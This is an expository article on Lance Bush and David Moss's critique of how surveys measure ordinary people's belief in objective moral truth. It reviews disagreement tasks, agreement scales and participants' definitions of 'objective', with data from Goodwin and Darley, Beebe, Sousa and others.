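# Lance Bush's critique of how researchers measure belief in objective moral truth

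## How studies test whether ordinary people believe in objective moral truth

Moral objectivism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what any person or culture thinks. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who run surveys and experiments) have tried to find out whether ordinary people hold this view. Lance Bush, an instructor at Virginia Tech with a doctorate in psychology from Cornell, studies the methods of this research, often with David Moss of Canterbury Christ Church University. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants do not interpret the survey questions as the researchers intend. If they are right, researchers cannot use the answers to determine what the public believes about the nature of morality.

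### Objectivism, relativism and two meanings of "objective"

Suppose someone steals a bicycle, and two bystanders disagree about whether that was wrong. They are arguing about a first-order moral question, which is one about what is right or wrong. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. An objectivist thinks that if the theft was wrong, it was wrong regardless of what anyone believes. A moral relativist thinks the claim that it was wrong is true only relative to the standards of a person or group, so it could be true by one bystander's standards and false by the other's.

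Many philosophers call objectivism "moral realism" and its denial "moral anti-realism". Relativism is one form of anti-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists two forms that deny moral facts altogether. Noncognitivists think moral claims are neither true nor false, and that people who make them are expressing something like approval or disapproval. Error theorists think moral claims aim to state facts, but that no such facts exist.

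"Objective" can also refer to either mind-independence (being true regardless of what anyone believes or feels) or scope (how widely a moral standard applies). Richard Joyce separates the two in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*. If "good" just meant "Caesar approves of it", morality would depend entirely on a mind, but the same standard would apply to everyone. Two people who disagreed about stealing could not both be right, because Caesar either approves of it or he doesn't. Joyce uses tallness as an example of something relative that doesn't depend on opinion, since a man can be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player whatever anyone thinks. He concludes that some kinds of relativism are compatible with realism. Most survey researchers, however, set relativism against objectivism.

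The distinction matters for surveys because a researcher may record a participant's answer about scope as a belief about mind-independence. This confusion is easy to make because, as Bush and Moss point out, some researchers contrast objectivism with subjectivism, others contrast absolutism or universalism with relativism, and they cite one another's results as if these contrasts were the same.

### Why philosophers want to know

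Philosophers made claims about ordinary moral belief long before anyone ran a survey, and some used them in the presumptive argument for objectivism. According to this argument, people experience right and wrong as matters of fact and talk about them that way, and we should take such appearances at face value unless we have a reason not to. Opponents of objectivism therefore carry the burden of proof. David Brink, in *Moral realism and the foundations of ethics* (1989), compares ethics with our belief in the external world: "We begin as (tacit) cognitivists and realists about ethics." On this account, people abandon realism only when objections lead them to. David McNaughton went further and held that the realist need only rebut the other side's arguments.

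Even philosophers who reject objectivism have mostly accepted that ordinary people believe in it. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, thought that ordinary speakers mean to describe objective moral facts, but that there are no such facts. *Aspects of Folk Morality* (Sarkissian, 2016) lists the usual reasons for thinking that ordinary people are objectivists: they say "murder is wrong" without adding "by my standards", they argue about moral questions with reasons, which they seldom do over whether a drink tastes good, and many of them think of morality as God's law.

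Even if a survey found that most people are objectivists, that would not settle the question in favor of objectivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an anti-realist can meet the burden of proof with good arguments, for instance by explaining how people came to hold a mistaken view. A survey finding that ordinary people are not objectivists could matter more, because the presumption in favor of objectivism would then have no basis.

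### Goodwin and Darley's experiments

The study that most later researchers borrowed from is by two Princeton psychologists. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, stated that they were after mind-independence and not scope. They also decided against asking people outright whether they were objectivists. People could understand that question in several ways, they reasoned, and the experimenters would never know which. (Bush and Moss would later make the same complaint about the method they chose instead.)

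Researchers looked at how people react to moral disagreement, using a test taken from philosophers such as Michael Smith. They classified people as objectivists about an issue if they thought that disagreement about it meant at least one side was mistaken. People who thought neither side had to be mistaken were classified as subjectivists, who take moral truth to depend on people's minds.

In the first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements of four kinds: facts, ethical claims, social conventions and matters of taste. They rated their agreement with each statement on a six-point scale, then said whether it was a true statement, a false statement, or "an opinion or attitude". While they worked on an unrelated task, the experimenter used each person's answers to pick five statements that the person felt strongly about, two of them ethical and one from each other category.

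Next came what researchers now call the disagreement task. For each of the five statements, the participants learned that someone else in the study sharply disagreed with them, and they chose what to conclude:

- the other person is surely mistaken
- perhaps neither side is mistaken
- "it could be that you are mistaken", with the dissenter in the right
- other

Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Participants scored 3 if they called a statement true or false and said that someone who disagreed was surely mistaken. They scored 1 if they called it an opinion and said that neither person had to be mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2. The option "it could be that you are mistaken" also counted as objectivist, because a person can be mistaken only if there is something to be mistaken about. Hardly anyone chose it.

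The second experiment had 76 participants, five of them from Princeton's theological seminary. It kept the disagreement task but replaced the "true, false, or opinion" question, because people might have been using "true" to show how confident they were. Participants instead said whether there could be a correct answer as to whether a statement was true.

| Kind of statement | Example | Mean score, Experiment 1 | Mean score, Experiment 2 |
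|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | Wearing pajamas and a bathrobe to a seminar is wrong behavior | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Participants treated ethical claims as nearly as objective as factual claims and much more objective than claims about taste. In the first experiment, 50 of the 100 ethical answers were fully objectivist, and in the second, 107 of 152 were. A third experiment, an online survey of 247 students, used three stories about a charitable donation, a false alibi and an abortion. Students who grounded their morals in a divine being tended to be more objectivist about all three, though the link was weak for the donation. Goodwin and Darley concluded that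 many of their participants arguably saw their ethical beliefs as true in a mind-independent way.

The high score for ethics needs careful interpretation because the experimenters used only strongly held beliefs in the disagreement task. In the first experiment, 84 percent of participants did this task with a statement about cheating on a lifeguard exam, 60 percent with the bank robbery, and none with abortion or stem cell research. The score describes how Princeton students think about acts that nearly all of them condemn. When Goodwin and Darley adjusted for strength of agreement, the gap between ethics and social convention was no longer statistically reliable in the first experiment, but it remained so in the second.

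### The finding of metaethical pluralism

The answers from the first stage, where everyone judged every statement, look quite different. Sixty-eight percent of participants called it true that opening fire on a crowded street is bad, and 61 percent said the same of the bank robbery. Thirty-six percent called it true that donating anonymously to charity is good, even though people agreed with that statement almost as strongly. Only 2 percent called it true that early abortion is permissible, while 92 percent called that an opinion. Thirteen of the 50 participants put all eight ethical statements in the same category.

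Later researchers kept finding that people's answers depend on the issue. Beebe (2015), in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics*, reports surveys that he and his collaborators ran in the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador. They asked a simpler question: when someone disagrees with you about a moral claim, can you both be right, or must one of you be wrong? The share of objectivist answers (that one must be wrong) again varied widely between issues, and younger people gave fewer of them in all four countries. In Bush and Moss's summary of this literature, a typical participant says that both sides can be correct about abortion but that someone must be wrong about racial discrimination. People who answer the same way on every issue are always a small minority.

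Many researchers conclude that ordinary people are metaethical pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. That would weaken the presumptive argument, which depends on people seeing morality in general as objective. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), which Bush co-authored, lists several things that shift people's answers, including how much consensus they perceive on an issue and whether they have just had a cooperative or a competitive conversation. Neither seems relevant to whether a moral claim is objectively true, and at least one philosopher has called ordinary metaethical judgment irrational on these grounds. Moss and colleagues add that recent studies have tended to find more relativist answers than objectivist ones.

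Some of the variation may instead come from how participants picture the disagreement. In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and others asked American students about a classmate who disagreed with a "Pentar", an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology. According to Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014), in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, participants were much more willing to deny that one party must be wrong when one of them was an alien. This suggested that people become relativists when they consider a radically different way of life. But Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action and, with their changes to the design, found high rates of objectivism. Participants in the earlier study may have assumed that the alien didn't understand what was happening.

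### From faulty wording to a deeper difficulty

Critics had already been criticizing the questions for some years. Beebe objected to the word "opinion". People have opinions about who will run for president, and those opinions can be true, so "true" and "opinion" are not alternatives. He also objected to "surely mistaken", because it invites people to report how confident they are. Anyone who thinks cheating is wrong must also think that a person who denies this is mistaken, and that is still only a first-order moral opinion.

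Reviewers complained that Beebe had no data showing that participants read the questions in these ways. He answered that he was criticizing construct validity, or how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and that this is partly a theoretical matter. That seems right, since reflection can show that a question has a second reading, but it takes evidence to show how many people adopt it. Beebe's remedy was to ask each participant a series of questions, including whether there is a single correct answer even if no one today is sure what it is.

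The fullest list of flaws is in Pölzler's *How to Measure Moral Realism* (2018), which sets out nine worries (the abstract gives the number as ten), each with a guideline for avoiding it. Some measures leave out whole forms of anti-realism. A noncognitivist who must choose between "both correct" and "one mistaken" has no suitable answer and may be counted as an objectivist. This may affect a fair number of people, since "neither belief is true or false" was the most popular non-objectivist answer when Beebe and a colleague offered it in an American telephone survey. Other measures overlook varieties of subjectivism. In one study of young children, researchers used a scenario in which two girls disagree about whether it is okay to hit and kick, and counted "only one belief is right" as an objectivist answer. Pölzler notes that a cultural relativist would give the same answer, because the girls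 appear to belong to the same culture.

Two worries are that studies measure something other than belief in objective moral truth. The "true, false, or opinion" question at best separates people who think moral claims can be true from people who don't, and a relativist can also call a moral claim true. Another study asked children whether it was good for one monkey to help another before there were any people. This tested whether they thought the action was good at all times, rather than whether they thought its goodness was independent of minds. An action could be good at all times because an ideal observer would always approve of it, and its goodness would still depend on a mind.

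Pölzler also warns against questions that prompt first-order moral judgments or judgments about certainty. In one early survey, one of the answers was that hitting people on a whim is not okay and that the character who said so was therefore right. A participant might choose it out of disapproval of hitting. Pölzler also takes up Beebe's objections to "surely" and to the answer "it could be that you are mistaken", which people may choose because they feel unsure. (Pölzler describes that answer as scored for subjectivism, but Goodwin and Darley scored it as objectivist. The objection to the wording holds either way.) Instructions can also mislead participants. The psychologist Jennifer Wright illustrated claims that are neither true nor false with examples such as the deliciousness of peanut butter ice cream. Because the examples were all evaluations, they may have encouraged people to think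 that moral claims are neither true nor false.

The last two worries are about how to interpret participants' answers. When philosophers debating objectivism call a moral claim "true," they mean that it correctly represents a moral fact, but a participant who says "that's true" may only be repeating that she agrees. Even a clear answer to a well-designed question may not reflect any view about objectivity, because the participant may not have one. Pölzler recommended that researchers have people explain their answers in their own words. He also sketched an improved disagreement task with four options, a forerunner of the survey he later ran with Wright. But he conceded that better design might not solve the problem if people have no determinate intuition to report.

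Bush and Moss roughly agree but go further. They think the problem comes less from avoidable design mistakes than from asking metaethical questions of people with no training in philosophy. In their experience, students often fail to grasp the subtle distinctions involved even after weeks of teaching, while survey participants get a paragraph of explanation at most. The questions are also remote from everyday moral talk, which is about things like whether Alex should have made that rude remark at the office party. And the wording can nearly always be read as a more ordinary question, which people will naturally answer instead.

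To rule out misreadings of their questions, researchers have to add technical vocabulary, which untrained participants are even less likely to understand. Without it, participants might say that morality depends on minds because punching people is wrong due to the pain it causes, and pain is mental. Objectivists don't deny that kind of dependence. Participants might also call it relativism when a gesture is wrong in one country and harmless in another, even if a single universal rule against needless insults explains the difference.

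This argument gives good reason to expect misunderstanding, but it cannot show how common it is, which Bush and Moss accept is an empirical question. They recommend interviews and closer analysis of written answers. They also see some promise in teaching participants the distinctions first, though they doubt a short survey leaves enough time for this. Their own evidence begins with the explanations that Goodwin and Darley's participants wrote for the disagreements, which Bush and Moss recoded and read very differently.

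## How participants misread questions about moral disagreement

Bush and Moss expect participants to misread the survey questions because metaethical distinctions are hard, unfamiliar and abstract, and because the questions can be read in more ordinary ways. They point out that professional philosophers spend much of their time accusing one another of missing some distinction. They also suspect that researchers have a "curse of knowledge", where people who know a distinction well find it hard to imagine not seeing it.

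The truth of a sentence can vary in ways that have nothing to do with relativism. "The hospital is not far" may be true for a driver and false for someone on foot, although the distance is an objective fact. "It would be wrong for me to take that person's life" may be true if the killing would be a planned murder and false if it would be self-defense. Participants who have never had to distinguish these kinds of variation may notice only that the answer depends on something and pick the option that seems to fit.

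### Supposing that the other person has a special case in mind

Nearly all the participants agreed with Goodwin and Darley's statement that opening gunfire on a crowded city street is morally bad. Those who got this statement in the disagreement task were supposed to assume that the person who disagreed with them had different moral beliefs. But it is hard to imagine anyone who thinks that shooting into a crowd is fine, and easier to suppose that the other person was thinking of a different situation. One participant suggested "certain circumstances like the protection of others if there was a threat".

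If so, the two people don't disagree about morality, because one condemns a massacre and the other approves of stopping one. An objectivist could correctly say that neither is mistaken, but the researchers would count that answer as subjectivist.

Goodwin and Darley anticipated this problem. They told participants to read each statement in a "normal" and unexceptional way, and that the other person had received the same instruction. Halfway through the first experiment, they replaced the gunfire statement with the one about robbing a bank, because gunfire was more likely to produce this kind of misreading. They also asked participants to write down what the source of the disagreement could be, and discarded the answer if the explanation showed that the participant hadn't pictured a real moral disagreement. For example, they discarded the answer of a participant who had imagined terrorists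 shooting and thought the other person might have imagined police officers. They discarded 7 of 102 responses in the first experiment and none in the second.

Bush and Moss went back to the explanations from the first experiment and coded 100 of the 102 (their dataset lacked the other two). A participant only had to attribute the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes to count as reading it correctly.

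| How Bush and Moss coded the explanation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 41% | The other person has different values |
| Unintended reading | 44% | The other person was imagining extreme circumstances that would excuse a bank robbery |
| Unclear | 15% | The other person has "misplaced his or her conscience" |

The remark about conscience could mean either that the other person holds immoral beliefs or that he shares the participant's beliefs but failed to apply them this time.

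Goodwin and Darley found 7 misreadings and Bush and Moss found 44, perhaps partly because they used different standards. Goodwin and Darley kept explanations that the other person was using "morally wrong" in a different sense, whereas Bush and Moss list differences of meaning among the ways of misunderstanding the task. The gunfire statement can't account for much of the gap. Only about 18 of the responses concerned it, so even if all of them were misreadings, most of the 44 came from other statements.

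A misreading rate of 44 percent would be a serious problem for any survey question, but it doesn't show that most participants misread this one. Between 41 and 56 percent read the disagreement as intended, depending on how many of those who gave unclear explanations understood it. Bush and Moss's claim that misreading is more common than understanding therefore needs support from the other kinds of misreading they describe. The percentages are also based on the first author's own counts, and since two teams got such different counts from the same explanations, a third might well get different ones again.

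These explanations are also hard to use because Goodwin and Darley asked participants why the disagreement might exist, not why they had answered as they did. A participant could decide that the other person was surely mistaken, then come up with unusual circumstances to explain how anyone could think such a thing. At least a few participants whose explanations Bush and Moss coded as misreadings must have said that someone was mistaken. Of the 100 answers about ethical statements that Goodwin and Darley report for the first experiment, only 22 were that neither side need be mistaken, and another 11 were "other". Adding the 7 discarded responses brings the total to 40, fewer than the 44 explanations coded as misreadings.

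Moss (2017) argues in *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods* that written explanations can reveal that a participant misunderstood a question but can't confirm that a participant understood it. Someone who writes that one person must be mistaken because there is only one moral truth and stealing is always wrong sounds like an objectivist, but may just be condemning theft forcefully. The writer may even be a relativist who is taking the standards of her own community for granted. Similarly, a comment that sounds relativist, such as "It would be up to the person", could mean that there is no objective answer, or only that the question is unsettled and people will have to use their judgment.

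Researchers who discard only the obvious misreadings will therefore keep many subtler ones, which is why Moss prefers interviews with follow-up questions. His point also applies to the recoding. A participant who wrote that the other person had different values had understood where the disagreement came from, but may still have misread "mistaken". The 41 percent passed one test of comprehension but might have failed others.

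### Judges from distant cultures

The dispute over a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and his collaborators provides better evidence that this misreading changes people's answers. Participants read about acts such as a man stabbing a random passerby to test a new knife. An American thought the act was wrong, and a second individual thought it was permissible. The second individual was another American, a member of an isolated Amazonian warrior tribe, or an extraterrestrial called a Pentar, whose species feels neither love nor pain and lives to reshape every object into a pentagon.

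Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. The average rating fell from 5.4 when both judges were American to 4.4 when one was the tribesman and 3.2 when one was the Pentar.

Sousa and colleagues, including Goodwin, suspected that participants thought the distant judges were evaluating a different act. Participants might have assumed, for example, that the tribesman took the stabbing for a ritual the victim had agreed to. The researchers repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and then asked what they had assumed, such as whether the second judge understood that the passerby did not want to be stabbed.

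| Second judge | At least one judge must be mistaken (1–7) | Second judge understood that the victim was unwilling (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Amazonian tribesman | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Pentar | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The two sets of ratings fall together, but the assumption explains only part of the drop in agreement. After Sousa and colleagues adjusted for what participants had assumed about the victim's wishes and American attitudes to the act, agreement was still 0.7 points lower for the tribesman and 1.1 points lower for the Pentar, compared with 0.9 and 1.5 before the adjustment. They also acknowledge that a correlation can't show that the assumption caused the answers. Participants reported their assumptions after answering, so some may have been looking for a way to justify their answers.

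In a second experiment, the researchers spelled out that the victim was innocent and stabbed against his will, and that the other judge knew Americans thought the act wrong. They also replaced the rating scale with three options: only the American is correct, both are correct, or there is no truth of the matter. Now 82 percent chose "only the American" when the other judge was also American, 74 percent when he was a tribesman, and 53 percent when the other judge was a Pentar. Some participants who still gave relativist answers added comments that only described the two judges. One wrote that "both believe their statements to be true", which an objectivist could also say.

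The third experiment is the most informative because Sousa and colleagues randomly varied what the Pentar could feel and understand. When it could neither feel pain nor understand that people dislike being stabbed, 48 percent of participants said that only the American was correct. When it still couldn't feel pain but did understand, 70 percent said so. When it had human feelings as well as understanding, the figure rose only to 74 percent. The Pentar rejected the American's verdict in all three versions, so participants were responding to how well it understood the act. In a later paper, Moss and colleagues call this a convincing challenge to the 2011 findings.

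Sousa and colleagues use this result to defend the view that people are objectivists about unjust harm. Bush and Moss's argument gives a reason to doubt that conclusion too. About 96 percent of participants in the third experiment thought the stabbing was wrong, and they could choose "only the American is correct" just to say so. Beebe had earlier made the same objection to "surely mistaken". Clarifying the scenario removes a misreading that inflates the number of relativists, but it leaves this second misreading, which inflates the number of objectivists.

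### When participants are unsure of the answer

Participants who picture the disagreement correctly can still misread the question. On an epistemic reading, they take a question about what is true to be about what can be known or is certain. The main evidence for this comes from statements about the physical world and history, which Beebe and a colleague included for comparison with the moral claims. They asked the same question about both kinds of statement, and American participants answered as follows.

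| Statement | "Both could be correct" |
|---|---|
| Frequent exercise usually helps people to lose weight | 75% |
| Global warming is due primarily to human activity | 61% |
| Julius Caesar did not drink wine on his 21st birthday | 45% |
| There is an even number of stars in the universe | 44% |
| New York City is further north than Los Angeles | 8% |

Similar questions about an unknowable historical event produced much the same result in other countries, with 53 percent of participants in China, 48 percent in Poland and 53 percent in Ecuador saying both people could be correct. Taken at face value, these answers would make about half of the participants in four countries relativists about what a historical figure did on a particular day. In 2004 the philosopher Shaun Nichols found some people who seemed to hold such a view of history, but they were rare.

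Bush and Moss offer a more plausible explanation. "It is possible for both of you to be correct" can mean that the two claims could be true together, or that either one might turn out to be the true one. Nobody knows what Caesar drank on his birthday, so "both could be correct" is a sensible answer under the second reading. Anyone can look up where New York is, and almost no participants give that answer when the disagreement is about its location.

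A 2004 study of children by Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues supports this. Some children said that two people could both be right about a fact that nobody in the story could know, such as why a dog hadn't eaten its food. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent of 5-year-olds, 41 percent of 7-year-olds and 66 percent of 9-year-olds appealed to uncertainty. One child explained, "They can both be right because there's no way to know for sure." Unlike Goodwin and Darley's participants, these children were explaining their own answers. But they were talking about facts, so the study can't show how often adults read a moral question the same way.

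Uncertainty doesn't explain all the odd answers. The highest figure in the table is for exercise, and few people doubt that exercise often helps with weight loss. Beebe suggests that participants were thinking of other influences, such as diet, so two people could each be right about different cases. This explanation is closer to the misreading of the gunfire statement. He makes a similar point about giving to charity, which drew the fewest objectivist answers of his moral statements. Two people can agree that they ought to give and still disagree about how much and to whom.

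The wording of the question also matters. In their second experiment, Goodwin and Darley used an almost identical statement about exercise but asked whether there can be a correct answer about whether it is true. Only 16 percent said no. Nearly all their participants were Princeton undergraduates, so the comparison with Beebe's 75 percent is rough, but a difference in education is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

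The same experiment is also evidence against dismissing all the relativist answers about morality as misreadings. With the wording that eliminated most of the odd answers about exercise, 78 percent still said there could be no correct answer about whether early abortion is permissible, and 83 percent said the same about helping a dying friend to end his life. Many participants may have thought that there was no objective truth about abortion. Or they may have read this question epistemically as well, taking "can there be a correct answer" to mean "could anyone ever settle the matter".

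Goodwin and Darley found that people agreed strongly with many statements of taste, for instance that Bill Clinton was a better public speaker than George W. Bush, without treating them as objective. So participants weren't just reporting how strongly they held a view, as a simple version of the epistemic reading would suggest. This is weaker evidence against the epistemic reading than it seems, because people can be sure of their preference and still think that nobody could prove it right.

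Sarkissian and his collaborators tested the idea more directly by asking whether only one judge had good reason for his belief or both did. Participants answered this differently from the question about who was mistaken, so they weren't treating the two as equivalent. Beebe replies that the strength of each side's reasons could still have influenced their answers. Almost everybody also condemns the acts in these studies, and people are more likely to adopt an epistemic reading when they are unsure.

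### Why objectivist answers follow consensus

The epistemic reading might also explain one of the strongest patterns in this research. Goodwin and Darley found in later work that people give more objectivist answers about moral issues on which they perceive more consensus. The correlation across issues was .84, so perceived consensus accounts statistically for about 70 percent of the variation in objectivist answers between issues. People also tend to agree more strongly with views they think are popular, but Moss and colleagues report that perceived consensus predicted objectivist answers even after accounting for how strongly participants themselves agreed. When the experimenters led participants to perceive more consensus, participants gave more objectivist answers.

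This is puzzling if people understood the question. Even a relativist who thinks public agreement makes murder wrong has no reason to think that a change in public opinion could make its wrongness objective.

Bush and Moss argue that a lack of consensus makes people unsure which side is right. Asked about euthanasia, they say that both sides could be correct, meaning that either might be. Asked about murder, they have no such doubt. Moss adds that some people may say nobody is mistaken as a way of conveying that reasonable people can disagree. (He and his co-authors later developed another social explanation, in which such answers signal tolerance.)

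Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, explain the pattern without assuming that participants misread the question. They think people use consensus as evidence. We might expect most people to eventually accept a claim that is true for everyone, but opinion to stay divided on a claim that is true only relative to different standards. Widespread agreement is therefore some reason to think a claim is universally true, and their experiments indicate that people do reason this way.

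Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that Nichols's defense of this reasoning as rational depends on several substantial assumptions, particularly that people form their moral beliefs independently. Agreement is much weaker evidence if people have copied their views from one another. But people could draw the inference even if it were a poor one.

The experiment that manipulated consensus can't show which of the two explanations is right, because both predict its result. Learning that opinion is divided could make participants less sure which side is right, as Bush and Moss think, or less sure that there is a single right answer, as Ayars and Nichols think.

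The responses to the factual statements support Bush and Moss. It is hard to believe that people think there is no fact about what Caesar drank on his birthday just because there is no consensus about it. Ayars and Nichols allow that some claims are so clearly universal that no level of consensus would change people's minds about them, and the claim about Caesar is presumably one of these. But then Ayars and Nichols need another explanation for the 45 percent, and the epistemic reading provides one.

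The question is less settled for moral claims. Bush and Moss say that their account fits better with the explanations people give, but the explanations they cite come from the children talking about the dog. Ayars and Nichols used a version of the disagreement task, so their results depend on participants having understood the question, which is the point in dispute. They were also studying whether people think there is a single true morality, which is about scope rather than mind-independence.

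Each account could be true of different participants. Beebe's proposed question, whether there is a single correct answer even if no one today is completely sure what it is, would help show which account fits which participants. Those who said "both could be correct" about euthanasia only because they were unsure should answer yes, while those who inferred from the controversy that there is no universal truth about euthanasia should answer no.

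## How participants misread agreement scales and the word "objective"

Instead of using the disagreement task, some researchers measure belief in objective moral truth by giving people general statements about morality and asking how strongly they agree with each one, as in a personality test. Participants then don't have to guess why someone disagrees about a moral issue. But each statement has to express a metaethical view and nothing else, which is hard to do in everyday words.

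### Statements with more than one meaning

Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı (2015), in *Without God, everything is permitted*, used a scale of this kind to study how religious and metaethical beliefs influence each other. They found, for instance, that people became less convinced of God's existence after reading a text arguing that moral truths are subjective. They adapted the scale's eight statements from Forsyth's 1980 Ethics Position Questionnaire. Bush and Moss found an unintended reading of each statement.

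| Statement | Metaethical reading | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| "What is moral varies on the basis of context and society." | Moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards | Societies have different moral beliefs, or the right action depends on the circumstances |
| "Since moral rules are not absolute, no definite judgments about them are possible." | There is no objective truth about moral rules | Moral rules have exceptions, or nobody can be certain about them |
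| People could not live together if morality differed from person to person | There is one morality for everyone | People need shared rules to get along |

An objectivist can agree with the first statement without contradicting herself. She may think that lying is usually wrong but right when it saves a life, and that this is true whatever anyone believes. She would then agree that what is moral varies with context, and the scale would count her as leaning toward relativism. The statement about living together concerns what would happen if people's morals differed. A relativist might agree with it because he worries about social conflict, and an objectivist might disagree because she lives in a city where people of many faiths get along.

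One of the other statements combines two claims, that cultures have different values and that no moral law is right or wrong in an absolute sense, so a participant who accepts only one of them has no good answer. Another says that the participant's own moral laws apply to everyone regardless of culture, race or religion. That is a claim about scope, but it also suggests imposing one's values on other people, which participants may reject out of tolerance.

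Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı recognized that the statements were unclear. They revised the scale and wrote three new items. In *Meta-ethics and the mortality* (2018), they then reported three experiments in which people gave less subjectivist answers after a reminder of death.

In 2019 Zijlstra, in *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measurement*, presented a broader scale, with four statements for each of five views:

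- universalism, on which moral norms apply to everyone
- absolutism, on which true moral judgments follow from basic principles without exceptions
- divine command theory, on which right and wrong depend on what God commands
- relativism
- the view that there are no moral truths

He gave the 20 statements to 404 people online and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. Statements about universalism and absolutism formed one group, those about relativism and the view that there are no moral truths formed a second, and those about divine command theory formed a third. A second sample of nearly 500 people confirmed the pattern.

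These results show that people answer the statements consistently, but they could also be misreading them consistently. One possible sign of misreading is the grouping of relativism with the denial of moral truth. Zijlstra points out that the two views are inconsistent, because if there are no moral truths, there are no relative ones either. He explains the grouping by the fact that both views reject a single objective morality. But participants may also have read both sets of statements as the same everyday observation that moral opinions differ and come from people's upbringing. One of the "no truth" items is that all ideas about right and wrong are products of individuals, cultures and communities "and nothing more", which someone could easily take as a remark about where moral ideas come from.

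Zijlstra also checked his scale against the disagreement task. He gave 203 participants a version of the 2011 study by Sarkissian and his collaborators, with the Amazonian tribesman as the second judge. Scores on the three groups of statements accounted for 34 percent of the variation in how strongly participants agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. This is weak support for the scale, because the same misreadings can affect both measures. A participant who is thinking of unusual circumstances will tend to say that several answers can be correct, and will hesitate to say that either judge must be wrong. One of the relativist items, that neither of two people with opposing moral beliefs is necessarily wrong, is nearly the same as the disagreement task.

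Bush and Moss asked people to explain why they agreed or disagreed with statements from the newer scales, including one by Collier-Spruel and colleagues. One of Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı's new items states that no ethical principle is so important that it should be part of every code of ethics. Participants often took this to be about whether moral rules should be written down. One thought human rights should be "in writing so that they are harder to violate", which is a sensible opinion about law but doesn't address whether human rights are objectively true.

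Participants also misread Zijlstra's relativist items. One item says that the question of what is right and wrong has many answers, and that these can be "equally correct". A participant agreed, saying that "sometimes there are extenuating circumstances" and that nobody can identify a single correct action until everything is known. An objectivist could say the same. The participant was thinking about missing information, as people also seem to do when they say that both sides could be correct about what Caesar drank.

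These explanations are better evidence than the ones Goodwin and Darley collected, because the participants were explaining their own answers. However, Bush and Moss give only examples and general descriptions. They say that "few" participants gave metaethical reasons for their answers to Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı's items and that participants "rarely" read Zijlstra's relativist items metaethically. They also say that the rates of misreading differed between items but were consistently high, but they don't report the rates. The examples prove that the misreadings occur, but not whether a researcher using Zijlstra's scale should expect a third of participants to misread it or nine tenths.

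### What people think "objective" means

Researchers can ask people more directly whether moral questions have objectively true answers. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017) did this in *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, their research on cooperative and competitive conversations. Participants considered whether people should be allowed to do something, then rated whether that question had "an objectively true answer", from 1 (definitely no objective truth) to 7 (definitely objective truth). They were less inclined to say there was an objective truth after a cooperative discussion than after a competitive one.

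Fisher and colleagues used "objective" to describe an answer that facts establish independently of any particular person's judgment. This definition still leaves some room for relativism, since a cultural relativist can say that moral facts depend on a whole society and not on any particular person. The bigger problem is that participants may not have had anything like this definition in mind.

Bush and Moss tested this with 57 American adults from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked participants to explain in a text box, with no further instructions, what it means to call moral truth objective. Bush sorted the answers by whether they described mind-independence. Moss then sorted them independently, and the two discussed the answers they disagreed on. They could not resolve every disagreement, so they report separate final counts.

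| Coding | Intended meaning | Unintended meaning | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, before discussion | 7 (12.3%) | 41 (71.9%) | 9 (15.8%) |
| Bush, final | 3 (5.3%) | 45 (78.9%) | 9 (15.8%) |
| Moss, final | 0 | 44 (77.2%) | 13 (22.8%) |

Twenty-three participants (40.4 percent) described something closer to relativism, or to the fact that moral beliefs vary. One participant's reason for calling something objective was that "everyone has different views on what is moral or not". These participants seem to have thought that "objective" means roughly what philosophers mean by "subjective". If they used Fisher's scale that way, their 7 would mean what the researchers meant by a 1.

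Other participants thought that a moral truth is objective when the person judging is unbiased. This is an ordinary meaning of the word, as when people ask a judge or a journalist to be objective. Bush and Moss say that these participants used the word correctly. The question was ambiguous, and the participants answered it in a sense the researchers hadn't intended.

Bush and Moss coded the answers themselves when they already expected to find misunderstanding, which is a bigger concern than the small sample. They agreed on 91.2 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.764. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) This shows that they applied similar standards, but those standards may have been too strict. With 57 people, chance could easily move the 40 percent figure by about 12 points in either direction, but even the lower figure would mean that many people reversed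 the meaning.

For instance, Bush first accepted the answer "it means it's a fact, not an opinion" as correct, but then questioned it because relativists also think there are moral facts, which are facts about what is true by some standard. A philosopher would notice that, but an ordinary person who contrasts facts with opinions may well have a rough idea of mind-independence. Still, strict coding can explain only part of the result. Even under Bush's more generous first coding, and with every unclear answer counted as correct, 72 percent of participants gave an unintended meaning.

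The other difficulty is that defining a word is harder than understanding it. Most people would struggle to define "cause" or "luck", though they use both words correctly. A participant who defines "objective" poorly might still understand it in a question that gives some context. Fisher's question gives a little, because it is about the answer to a particular question and contrasts "objective truth" with "no objective truth".

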